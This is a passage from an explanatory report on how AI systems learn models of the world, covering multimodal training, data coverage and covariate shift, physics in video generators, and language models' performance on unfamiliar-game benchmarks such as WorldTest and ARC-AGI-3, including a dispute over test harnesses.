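| Building towers from 5 to 12 blocks, largest model | 13.0 | 16.6 |

Most of the largest model's ability on these problems came from text. Increasing the model's size without adding images raised the score by about 25 percentage points, while adding images raised it by about 4. The benefit of images did not grow steadily with model size; it was 3.6 points in the second-smallest model and about 1.2 in two of the larger ones.

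Images helped most consistently with problems that require tracking how things are arranged. Averaged over training, the largest model with images led by 2.9 points at locating objects, 3.0 at navigation and 5.2 at planning. For spatial relations, geometry and everyday physics, the average difference was less than 0.6 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can often solve these problems through language or explicit rules.

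In the block problems, the model trained with blanks produced 1,121 legal plans that failed to reach the goal, compared with 523 for the model trained on images. But the model trained on images broke the rules 882 times, compared with 427 for the other model, for example by trying to pick up a block with another on top of it. Images may have improved its grasp of the target arrangement, but they did not reliably teach it which moves are possible.

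These differences come from one pair of models at each size. The result for tall towers, for instance, is 14 more solved problems out of 385, and another training run might change it.

### Video, captions and competition for capacity

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images or a mixture. The model trained on text and video predicted ordinary web text at least as well as the text-only model, while the model trained on text and captioned images predicted it worst. All the models with visual data did slightly worse than the text-only model on a separate collection of notes that was less similar to the training text.

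Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused the harm, because their language differs from that of ordinary web pages. Two results support this: video without captions did not hurt performance on web text, and captions that differed more from web text tended to hurt it more. The models with visual data also received twice as many tokens and more computing, so the experiment shows that models can train on text and video together without harm, but not that video is a better use of the same tokens and computing.

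Two smaller experiments kept the total amount of training data fixed. One tested models on questions about pictures. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

The other experiment tested a world model directly. Given four images from a robot's camera and a movement command, the model had to predict what the camera would show next. A planner then tried out sequences of commands in the model and chose the one whose predicted final image looked most like the goal. Replacing half of 100 billion tokens of robot recordings with other data led to more accurate routes, and ordinary video helped most. Zhu describes video and robot recordings as complementary, since video shows how scenes usually change and the recordings show how they respond to actions.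 In a further test, the model already performed competitively when robot recordings made up only 1 per cent of the training data.

Adding a second kind of data can still make a model worse, because the two kinds compete for its capacity. In an ordinary network, every parameter helps process every token. If a change to a parameter improves predictions about images but worsens predictions about text, training has to balance the two. The best mixture of data also changes as models grow. Tong and colleagues estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing calls for about 11 times as much text but 18 times as much visual data, so a mixture that suits one kind will contain too little or too much of the other.

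One remedy is to give each kind of data some parameters of its own. When Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate layers in part of the network, perplexity on text fell from 15.9 to 15.1. (A perplexity of 15 is the uncertainty of a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.) It fell to 12.5 when they used a network that sends each token to only a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. In a network of this type with 256 experts, most came to specialise in text, even though the training method encouraged equal use of the experts. Some experts, particularly in later layers, handled both text and images.

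These changes increased the total number of parameters but not the computing needed per token. The ordinary network had 1.5 billion parameters, the one with separate layers had 2.3 billion, and the one with 256 experts had 13.5 billion. So part of the improvement probably comes from extra capacity rather than reduced competition.

### Sound

There is little evidence on what sound adds. Neither Wu's nor Tong's experiments included sound, so they can't show whether adding it would teach a model more about the world. The videos were silent images taken once per second, which also leaves out most fast movement.

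Koepke and colleagues compared sound with text, using 100,000 recordings and their captions. As with images, the overlap between the closest neighbours in an audio model and those in a language model shrank as the collection grew, but the overlap among the nearest 1 per cent held steady. More capable language models did not match the audio model any better, whereas for video there was a slight improvement. The researchers suggest that the captions may have been too short to reveal an improvement for sound. They tested fewer models and smaller collections than they had for images, and they compared existing models, so their results do not show the effect of adding sound to training.

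There are good reasons to expect sound to add something. A transcript of a conversation keeps the words but usually loses the tone, pauses and interruptions. A microphone can pick up a bed rolling towards a corner before it comes into any camera's view. But sound could be largely redundant for many tasks, and only training experiments like Wu's could settle how much it adds.

### Which tasks need more than text?

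A formal mathematical proof is a sequence of symbols, and a computer can check every step by applying written rules. The text therefore contains every fact about the proof's validity, and pictures or recordings can't add any. In Wu and colleagues' language tests, the models trained on images scored higher in some categories, but not in mathematics.

Images can still make such a task easier to learn. The text of the block problems also contained everything needed to solve them, and a conventional search program could do so without using images. Yet the largest model solved more of them after training on images. Mathematicians likewise draw diagrams for proofs that don't depend on them. For tasks of this kind, images are at most one way to learn what a model could also learn from enough text or work out by calculation.

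A system that reads only text is at a disadvantage when the text leaves out relevant facts. Suppose a hospital gives a monitoring system written notes about its patients, and some of the notes say only "patient coughed". Three in ten of these patients have a wet cough that requires a nurse, and nothing else in the notes distinguishes them from the others. The system's best rule is never to call a nurse, which is wrong in 30 per cent of cases. Using a larger model or training it on more of other people's writing would not help. A nurse who can hear the coughs and judges nine in ten of them correctly will outperform any system that reads only these notes. If she starts writing "wet cough" or "dry cough" in the notes, the system can match her without hearing anything.

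## Does broader training data reduce the accuracy that is needed?

The monitoring system that receives only "patient coughed" fails because its notes leave out a fact it needs. When the data do contain the relevant facts, a system may not need to learn the rule that connects them. If training covered nearly every case the system will encounter, it can interpolate, estimating an answer from training cases on either side.

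Suppose the hospital robot has to predict how far it will roll after it brakes. The true distance in metres is 0.5v², where v is its speed in metres per second. The robot doesn't know this formula, so it draws straight lines between neighbouring entries in a log of past stops. With entries at 1 and 2 metres per second, it predicts 1.25 metres for a speed of 1.5, but the true distance is 1.125. With an entry every 0.25 metres per second, its largest error in that range falls from 12.5 centimetres to 0.8. But if the robot runs down a ramp at 4 metres per second and extends the last line in its log, it predicts 5.75 metres with the denser log and 5 with the sparser one, and it rolls 8.

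Extra log entries make the robot's predictions more accurate at the speeds they cover. Once the log reaches the robot's top speed, the remaining large errors no longer matter, because they all concern speeds at which the robot never drives. The accuracy it needs at the speeds it does drive stays the same. If the robot has to stop within 10 centimetres of a chosen spot, its prediction for the speed it is driving must be accurate to within 10 centimetres, whether the prediction comes from a formula or a log.

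### From training error to error in use

A robot's training data and its working day may contain the same kinds of case in different proportions. If x is a kind of case, p_train(x) and p_use(x) are its shares of training and of use, and e(x) is the model's error rate on it, then:

error in use = Σ p_use(x) e(x) = Σ p_train(x) × [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] × e(x)

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses a general form of this identity. If no kind of case is more than C times as common in use as in training, replacing every ratio with C can only make the sum larger. Therefore:

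error in use ≤ C × training error

Training error here means the error on new cases drawn in the same proportions as the training data, not on the training cases themselves, which a model could memorise.

Suppose blocked corridors make up 0.1 per cent of the training cases and 10 per cent of the cases in use. They are 100 times as common in use, so a model with a training error of 0.1 per cent could have an error of up to 10 per cent in use. A model that misjudges every blocked corridor and nothing else would have these error rates.

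Now suppose an engineer adds recordings until blocked corridors make up 5 per cent of the training data. C falls to 2, so a training error of 0.1 per cent guarantees an error in use of at most 0.2 per cent. To be sure of beating a porter who is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the robot needs a training error below 2.5 per cent, whereas with the old data it needed one below 0.05 per cent. In this sense, broader data reduces the accuracy needed.

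But the new recordings help only if the model learns from them. If it still misjudged every blocked corridor, its training error would rise to 5 per cent and its error in use would stay at 10 per cent. The mistake would now account for a large part of the training error, so training would be more likely to correct it, and if it didn't, an engineer could see the problem in the score. Something similar probably helped the Manhattan navigation model trained on random walks, whose data included the wrong turns that follow a detour.

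C depends on the mixture of training data, not its amount. If an engineer doubles the training set by adding street scenes that the robot will never meet, each hospital case has half its former share, so C doubles and the guarantee becomes twice as loose, even though the model has trained on as many hospital trips as before. In practice, developers seldom know how often each kind of case will occur in use. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the research assumes that the ratio has an upper limit or that its exact values are known. The ratio is infinite for any kind of case that occurs in use but not in training.

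### Ten billion combinations

It is hard for training data to include every kind of case when each kind is a combination of features. If the robot's travel time depends on ten features, such as the hour, the load and the floor covering, and each has ten possible values, there are ten billion (10¹⁰) combinations. A log of a billion trips, no two alike, would cover a tenth of them.

If each feature adds its own delay regardless of the others, the robot needs only 10 × 10 = 100 values, and it can add up the right ten for any trip. If every pair of features also has a joint effect, there are 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, so the robot needs another 4,500 values, still far fewer than ten billion. But this works only if the features combine as assumed, so the robot replaces broad data with accurate knowledge of how the environment is organised.

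Networks only partly learn such structure. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and larger models built on it were less accurate on pairs of concepts that rarely occurred together in training. This suggests that the models had not fully separated the two concepts.

More varied training data can improve accuracy on unseen combinations of features. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained networks on simple images, such as coloured shapes and digits, then tested them on combinations left out of training. Accuracy rose with the number of different values a feature could take, even when each value appeared in the same number of combinations. If each value appears in three combinations, going from five values to ten for each of two features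 reduces the share of possible combinations covered in training from 60 to 30 per cent. It also doubles the number of combinations in training, which may account for part of the benefit.

### How often a model has met a concept

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of coverage in image–text data, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, taken from 27 tests of image recognition, search and generation, appeared in five training sets. An example counted only if the caption contained the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators.

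For CLIP, accuracy rose in a straight line as the number of examples grew exponentially:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

If each tenfold increase in examples of a concept raised accuracy on it by 10 percentage points, going from 50 to 80 per cent would take 1,000 times as many examples. The image generators' scores also rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase.

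Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training set is more likely to contain near-copies of the test pictures. They examined a model trained after the 50 million examples most similar to the test pictures were removed from a set of 200 million. Its accuracy was much lower overall, but still rose with concept frequency in the same way. The pattern also appeared in models trained entirely on artificial images and captions.

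More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues made a new test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the worm snake. All 40 versions of CLIP they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, by up to 20 percentage points. Among the larger models, the gap was smaller for those that did better on ImageNet. Each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

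These results are correlational, and rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. A worm snake, for example, looks much like other small snakes. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. But the pattern makes the 100-fold ratio in the corridor example more worrying, because it suggests that errors tend to be concentrated in the rare cases. Collecting ten times as many web pages doesn't change that ratio if every concept becomes ten times as common. It raises accuracy on each concept by about the same few points. Deliberately collecting examples of worm snakes also increases their share of the data.

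### Moving balls inside and outside the familiar range

Photographs of snakes follow no simple formula that a network could have learned instead of examples. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, studied a setting that does. They trained video generators from scratch on videos of simulated balls that roll at a constant speed, collide or fall in a curve. Each generator received the first three frames and continued the video, and the researchers measured the balls' speeds in the result.

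For a ball rolling at a constant speed, the largest model in the main comparison, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This was close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. When the ball's size or speed was outside the range, the model's error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

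Gaps inside the range reduced accuracy much less. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, it tended to shift intermediate speeds towards one group or the other. As they narrowed the gap, the model began to get most of the missing speeds right. Filling in part of the gap also helped, even with the same total number of videos. In collisions, the model did well on combinations of speeds that the training data surrounded and badly on those beyond its outer edge.

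Kang and colleagues also tested new combinations in a more complicated simulation. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which gives 70 possible sets. The researchers kept ten sets for testing and trained on some or all of the other 60, with 100,000 videos of each set. People judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Sets of objects in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar sets (%) | Implausible videos, new sets (%) |
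|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3 | 67 |
| 30 | 3,000,000 | 3 | 18 |
| 60 | 6,000,000 | 2 | 10 |

The six sets included every possible pair of the eight objects, but the model still couldn't handle new groups of four. Because the number of videos grew along with the number of sets, the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data. A smaller model trained on all 60 sets produced implausible videos for 24 per cent of the new groups, so model size mattered too.

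The models seemed to copy the most similar training case when tested outside the range of their training data. One model learned only from videos of fast balls and mirror images of those videos. When given a slow ball rolling to the right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. In another experiment, all the training videos showed either red balls or blue squares. In all 1,400 tests, the model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls.

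One can reasonably object to calling this a failure, because videos of balls at speeds between 1 and 4 don't rule out a world in which faster balls behave differently. People who expect faster balls to behave the same way learned that elsewhere. A system therefore needs some assumption to predict beyond its data, just as the robot's straight lines determined its prediction for the ramp. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) makes this argument, citing earlier work which found that a network's architecture determines how it extrapolates. The paper describes a video model built to continue learned motion beyond the training range, but leaves richer, real-world scenes to future work. The objection doesn't apply to the ball that turned round, however, since no training video showed a ball doing that.

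### Realistic videos with wrong physics

Commercial video generators train on far more varied data than models trained on simulated balls. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 physical scenes, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles, which gave 396 videos. A model received the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a description, and had to generate the next five seconds. The Physics-IQ score combines four comparisons with the real video, including where, when and how much things moved. Two real recordings of the same scene, compared the same way, score 100.

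The best of the eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5 on Physics-IQ. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each scene, it identified the generated one only 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and 86.9 per cent of the time for the least realistic model. Realism did not correlate significantly with Physics-IQ score, but with only eight models, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.7 to be significant.

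Some errors looked like the copying that Kang and colleagues had found. In an early trial, a model called Lumiere received a video of a red pool table and immediately turned the table green, the usual colour. In Runway Gen 3's video of a match being lowered into water, a candle appeared and caught fire. But a video can also lose points on Physics-IQ for reasons other than bad physics, such as cutting to another camera angle, as Sora often did, or showing a possible outcome that differs from the recorded one.

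In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found problems with more than half of the test's samples, such as unclear prompts and movements unrelated to the experiment. After correcting these problems and revising the score, they tested six newer models, including Grok Imagine, Sora 2 and Wan 2.2. The models scored between 25.3 and 34.8.

These figures are not comparable with those from 2025 because the scoring changed. With the original prompts and scoring, Wan 2.2 scored 35.4, compared with 22.8 for the best model that worked from a single image in 2025. A single run of Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, but the version available in April 2026 scored 12.7, or 25.3 with better prompts. The highest score on the original test known to Rädsch and colleagues was 62.6, from a method that uses a separate world model to guide a video generator. There has been progress, but all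 of these scores are well below that of a second real recording.

Other tests measure movement more directly. *RigidBench* (2026) compared eight models, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, on the motion of solid objects. The two versions of Seedance followed the correct paths most closely, but their frames were the least similar to the reference video overall, while Wan 2.2's were the most similar. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models generally do worse when a scene involves several physical laws in succession than when it involves one, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

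Developers report faster progress. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives the model a score of 3.31 for physical phenomena, up from 1.92 for the previous version. Sora 2 Pro and Kling 3.0 each scored 2.77, and Veo 3.1 scored 2.33. These are the developer's own ratings, and they come from an evaluation of how well videos follow prompts.

A model may also contain information it does not use. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that researchers could decode from video generators' internal activity whether a scene was physically plausible, even when the generators' own videos broke the same physical laws. As with the chess networks, decoding information from a model does not show that the model uses it.

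### Asking for a particular value

A video can look plausible and still show the wrong amount of gravity. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three freely available video generators for specific physical values, then calculated the values shown by tracking objects in the videos. They asked CogVideoX for a thrown object under gravity of between 5 and 15 metres per second squared. The gravity in the videos hardly changed with the request and depended instead on the random seed, which sets the noise from which generation starts. DynamiCrafter made a ball bounce with almost no loss of speed whatever bounciness they requested, although they could measure only a quarter of its videos.

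Copying the nearest training case can't fully explain this, because the result would then depend on the request. The models were fairly old, and the scenes were bare drawings unlike ordinary videos, so newer models might do better on realistic scenes. The error doesn't matter to someone who wants an attractive clip of a bouncing ball, but an engineer who uses the generator to predict where the ball will land needs the right value.

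### A law learned from narrow data

The strongest evidence that video generators can learn more than typical cases comes from a much narrower training set. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six existing video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a ceiling lamp during an earthquake. The videos combined 91 earthquake records with 15 buildings. The training rewarded the models only for producing the right video and did not state any physical laws.

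Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests, partly because some of the new inputs describing the ceiling's movement had no effect until training began. Afterwards, the best model, a version of Wan 2.2, predicted the lamp's horizontal position in 400 unfamiliar cases with an average error of 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel. These cases included new earthquakes and buildings, longer and shorter lamps, and other objects such as a birdcage. When the researchers stopped, halved or replaced the shaking halfway through, which never happened in the training videos, the model followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

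To find out what the models had learned, the researchers tested a small effect that ordinary swings barely show. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. Without friction, its period is approximately:

T = T₀ (1 + θ² / 16)

Here θ is the largest angle of the swing in radians, and T₀ is the period of a very small swing. With the smaller terms that the formula leaves out, the period of a 60-degree swing is 7.1 per cent longer than that of a 10-degree swing. The terms behind this effect accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos. Even so, five of the six models reproduced the longer period when given two seconds of a true swing to continue.

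When given only a still picture of an object held at 60 degrees, most of the models failed. Only Wan generated the correct swing, in three of four trials. Hunyuan, which had the second-smallest error in predicting positions, showed the object hanging motionless in the air. The training videos may have caused this mistake, because objects in them started at rest and moved only when the ceiling did. As with the lost taxi in Manhattan, a model may have learned a rule well and still fail to work out the state to which it should apply the rule.

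This result weakens the conclusion that video generators only copy. But the training data included a small version of the effect, and every test involved much the same kind of motion, so the models did not have to go as far beyond their training as Kang's did. Unlike Kang's, they had also already been trained on a broad range of video. That may have made the law easier to learn, but the models did not produce a normal swing until they had trained on examples of this particular system.

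### Where breadth runs out

Even large datasets miss some rare events. If a pipe bursts in a corridor on one trip in a million, a log of a million trips has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such trip. If the robot drove into the water every time, its error rate would hardly change, because bursts are so rare and a destroyed robot counts as one error, just as a late delivery does. AI weather models have a similar weakness with the strongest cyclones. To handle such events, a system needs a rule that holds outside its training data, training examples chosen to cover them, or a way to stop and ask for help.

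The bound on error in use also assumes that the right answer for each case stays the same. Suppose the robot's log contains thousands of evening trips through the east corridor, and the hospital then starts locking that corridor at six o'clock. The log covers evening trips thoroughly, so C may be close to 1, but the robot's predictions for them are now wrong. A broader log helps only if it includes hospitals that lock their corridors and some sign that lets the robot recognise them. Otherwise, the robot has to notice that its predictions have become wrong.

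An opponent can make C as large as the gaps in the data allow. If a kind of position makes up 0.1 per cent of a Go program's training and an opponent can bring it about in every game, the ratio is 1,000. A training error of 0.1 per cent then guarantees nothing, because all the errors may fall in those positions and the program may lose every game. People defeated KataGo with rings of stones by exploiting this kind of gap. To prevent such attacks, training has to cover whatever positions an opponent can find, not only the usual ones.

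Combining sources doesn't fill gaps that they share. Suppose three collections each lack 10 per cent of the kinds of case a system will meet. If the gaps are independent, only 0.1 per cent of the kinds are missing from all three, but if the gaps are the same, the figure is still 10 per cent. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97 in the concept frequencies of four image–text collections, even though the collections differed greatly in size and in how their contents were selected. A test set drawn from the same sources is likely to have the same gaps, so the model's score will not reveal them.

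## How well do today's general-purpose AI models understand the situations they act in, and does that limit them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train on such varied data that almost any ordinary test resembles something they have already seen. Researchers therefore invent small worlds with unfamiliar rules to test whether the models can learn how a new situation works. In 2025, people did much better than the leading models in such worlds. By September 2026, the best model could finish one set of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, though its score depended heavily on how much information it could keep from one move to the next.

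### What Marcus and LeCun claim

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that language models fail to build and update adequate models of the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, an early reply to him, summarises his argument roughly as saying that language models make ridiculous mistakes that nobody who could model the world would make, so they must lack that ability, and more data will only turn them into giant lookup tables. In Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus said that the models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) reports his view that generative AI is too flawed to be transformative.

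*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, uses the Tower of Hanoi as one of its examples. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of eight discs takes at least 255 moves. A system that had the rules exactly right but made a mistake on 1 per cent of its moves would finish without an error only 8 per cent of the time. Such failures are a good reason not to trust the system with long procedures, but they don't show that its model of the puzzle is wrong.

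Astral Codex Ten replies that people don't have tidy world models either; they have messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. This is a fair answer to the claim that one absurd mistake proves an AI has no world model, but it doesn't show that AI's approximation is as good as people's.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a different objection. He told a conference in July 2026 that language models will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun has reportedly raised $1 billion for a company that builds models of the physical world, so he has a financial interest in being right. One reply is that many leading models now train on images as well as text, though in Wu and colleagues' experiments images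 raised scores on spatial problems only modestly. Those problems were written in words, however, and didn't test the physical understanding LeCun has in mind.

Both critics' views allow for AI succeeding at narrow tasks. LeCun calls language models useful and says they handle sequences of symbols well. Marcus objects to generative AI rather than to AI as a whole, and expects great benefits from systems that combine scientists' causal reasoning with computing power. A language model that beats people at one task therefore does not refute either of them. Evidence that a model can learn how an unfamiliar environment works, as people do, would count more strongly against both views.

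### Exploring a world without a goal

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* that a good world model should answer many different questions about the same environment. They give the example of someone who cooks in the same kitchen every day and can guess how long a covered pot still needs, notice that the knives have moved and plan a whole meal. Their argument fits the theorem on general agents, which applies only to agents that succeed at many goals.

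Their method, WorldTest, has two phases. The participant first explores a small grid world with no goal or score, can restart it at any time, and decides when to stop. The participant then takes one of three kinds of test. In the first, part of the picture is missing and the participant chooses the right completion from six options. In the second, one of the world's rules changes partway through and the participant reports when. In the third, the participant must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without restarting. Warrier and colleagues built 43 worlds, including a growing plant and the strategy game Nim, and gave each world one test of each kind, for a total of 129 tasks.

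One study compared 517 people recruited online with five leading models of the time: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher in every environment and on every kind of test.

Warrier and colleagues set the human score for each task at the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, rather than the average, because some online participants make little effort. If the percentile is calculated in the usual way, five successes in 20 are enough for a perfect human score on a pass-or-fail task. Each model had only one attempt, so a model that succeeded as often would average 25 per cent. The comparison shows that people who tried hard did better than these models, but it exaggerates how far an ordinary participant outperformed them.

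The records of how people and models explored are more informative about Marcus's claim. Restarting the world and waiting a turn each made up about an eighth of the different actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7 per cent of each model's. Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before, as one would to check a hypothesis. The models repeated their earlier actions much less.

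The models also often failed to update their beliefs, as Marcus describes. In the missing-picture test, they sometimes recognised that what they saw contradicted the rules they had worked out earlier, but still applied the old rules. More expensive models scored better in 25 of the worlds, but not consistently better in the other 18. These models are now old, and the results don't show whether their successors have the same weakness.

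### From half a per cent to 62.7

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes another test of the same ability, which has newer results. The test consists of 135 small games, most of which the foundation keeps private. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, and the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the player has to learn by acting. The designers also checked that a million random moves would not complete any level after the first.

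A player gets a score for each completed level:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the player took, and h is the number taken by a mid-ranked person among those who completed the level. Because the ratio is squared, a player who takes twice as many actions as that person scores 25 per cent for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

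At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. This doesn't mean that it could solve one level in 200, because a system that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using three times as many actions as the human standard, would score 1/15 × 1/9, or 0.7 per cent. The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which the foundation required before considering a game for inclusion.

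| 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 |

Some of this rise may come from training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't establish what data Anthropic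 used. The ARC Prize Foundation made its private games deliberately different from the public ones, which limits but doesn't eliminate the benefit of such training.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It determines what the model receives at each turn, what it can keep from earlier turns and which tools it can use. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work.

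This made a large difference to Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The gap therefore comes mainly from what the model can carry over, not how much it reasons about each move. The Manhattan navigation model had a similar problem when it lost track of the taxi despite having a usable map.

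OpenAI had complained about the official set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. The model scored 38.3 per cent instead of 7.8 when that reasoning was retained and long histories were condensed. The two figures may not come from the same games, since 38.3 is almost five times 7.8 and OpenAI claims only a tripling in its title.

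François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, while a harness built for the benchmark is not. In the foundation's early tests, a harness from researchers at Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. On the first game, people had evidently supplied part of the understanding that the test was supposed to measure.

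The Standard score is better for comparing models, because they all work under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what someone could achieve with Astra's usual features. On either score, Astra learned the rules of many unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and calls the results "compact symbolic world models". Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels, a figure consistent only with the higher score. A system probably could not do this without predicting the effects of its actions fairly accurately.

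This is strong evidence against the view that language models can't learn how a new environment works. LeCun could reply that a game made of coloured cells, which waits for the player to move, is much closer to a sequence of symbols than a kitchen is. Marcus can point out that the foundation doesn't attribute the progress to ever more training data. It reports that, as of March 2026, language models that answer without first reasoning still did poorly on its original 2019 test. He may therefore be right about the returns from training data alone, even if he is wrong about the systems companies have built on top of it.

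### Agents with a perfect simulator

Planning ahead should matter most where mistakes waste a lot of time, money or equipment. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, observes that AI agents have become superhuman in games, mathematics and coding, where attempts take little time or money and computers can often check the results. Yang argues that agents lag in robotics, machine-learning engineering and laboratory science because attempts there are slow or expensive, and proposes that agents practise inside learned world models instead. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a laboratory also differs from a game in how much of the situation an agent can observe.

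A simulator is useful only to an agent that can use it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (January 2026) tested how well nine models that handle both text and images could use one. The tasks were to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find a place in a building, move objects with a robot arm and solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could try any action there before taking it for real. The table gives averages over the four tasks for five of the models.

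| Model | Cases in which it used the simulator (%) | Success without simulator (%) | Success with simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 20 | 20 |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to the simulator, and the other three gained at most two points. Gains on single tasks were sometimes larger. GPT-5's success on the frozen lake task, for instance, rose from 77 to 89 per cent. On questions about pictures, where a video generator served as the simulator, seven of the nine models used it in less than 10 per cent of cases, and accuracy hardly changed.

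Agents that consulted the simulator more often succeeded less often. This alone doesn't show that the simulator did harm, because agents may consult it more when a task is hard. But when Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate each action before taking it, average performance fell on every task. Many agents kept making new plans after each simulation without carrying any of them out. On the picture questions, they often simulated only their first guess, to confirm it, and didn't compare it with alternatives.

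These agents had an accurate model of their environment and still chose badly, so the model's accuracy did not limit them. None of them had trained with the simulator, whereas MuZero learned its model and how to plan with it together. Yang proposes training agents inside a world model, which this experiment didn't try. Qian and colleagues also didn't test Claude or Gemini, and newer models may use simulators better.

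### Persuading experts' audiences

A system with the wrong rules for a game will usually lose, but in a conversation a false statement may be as effective as a true one. Researchers can therefore measure success and factual accuracy separately.

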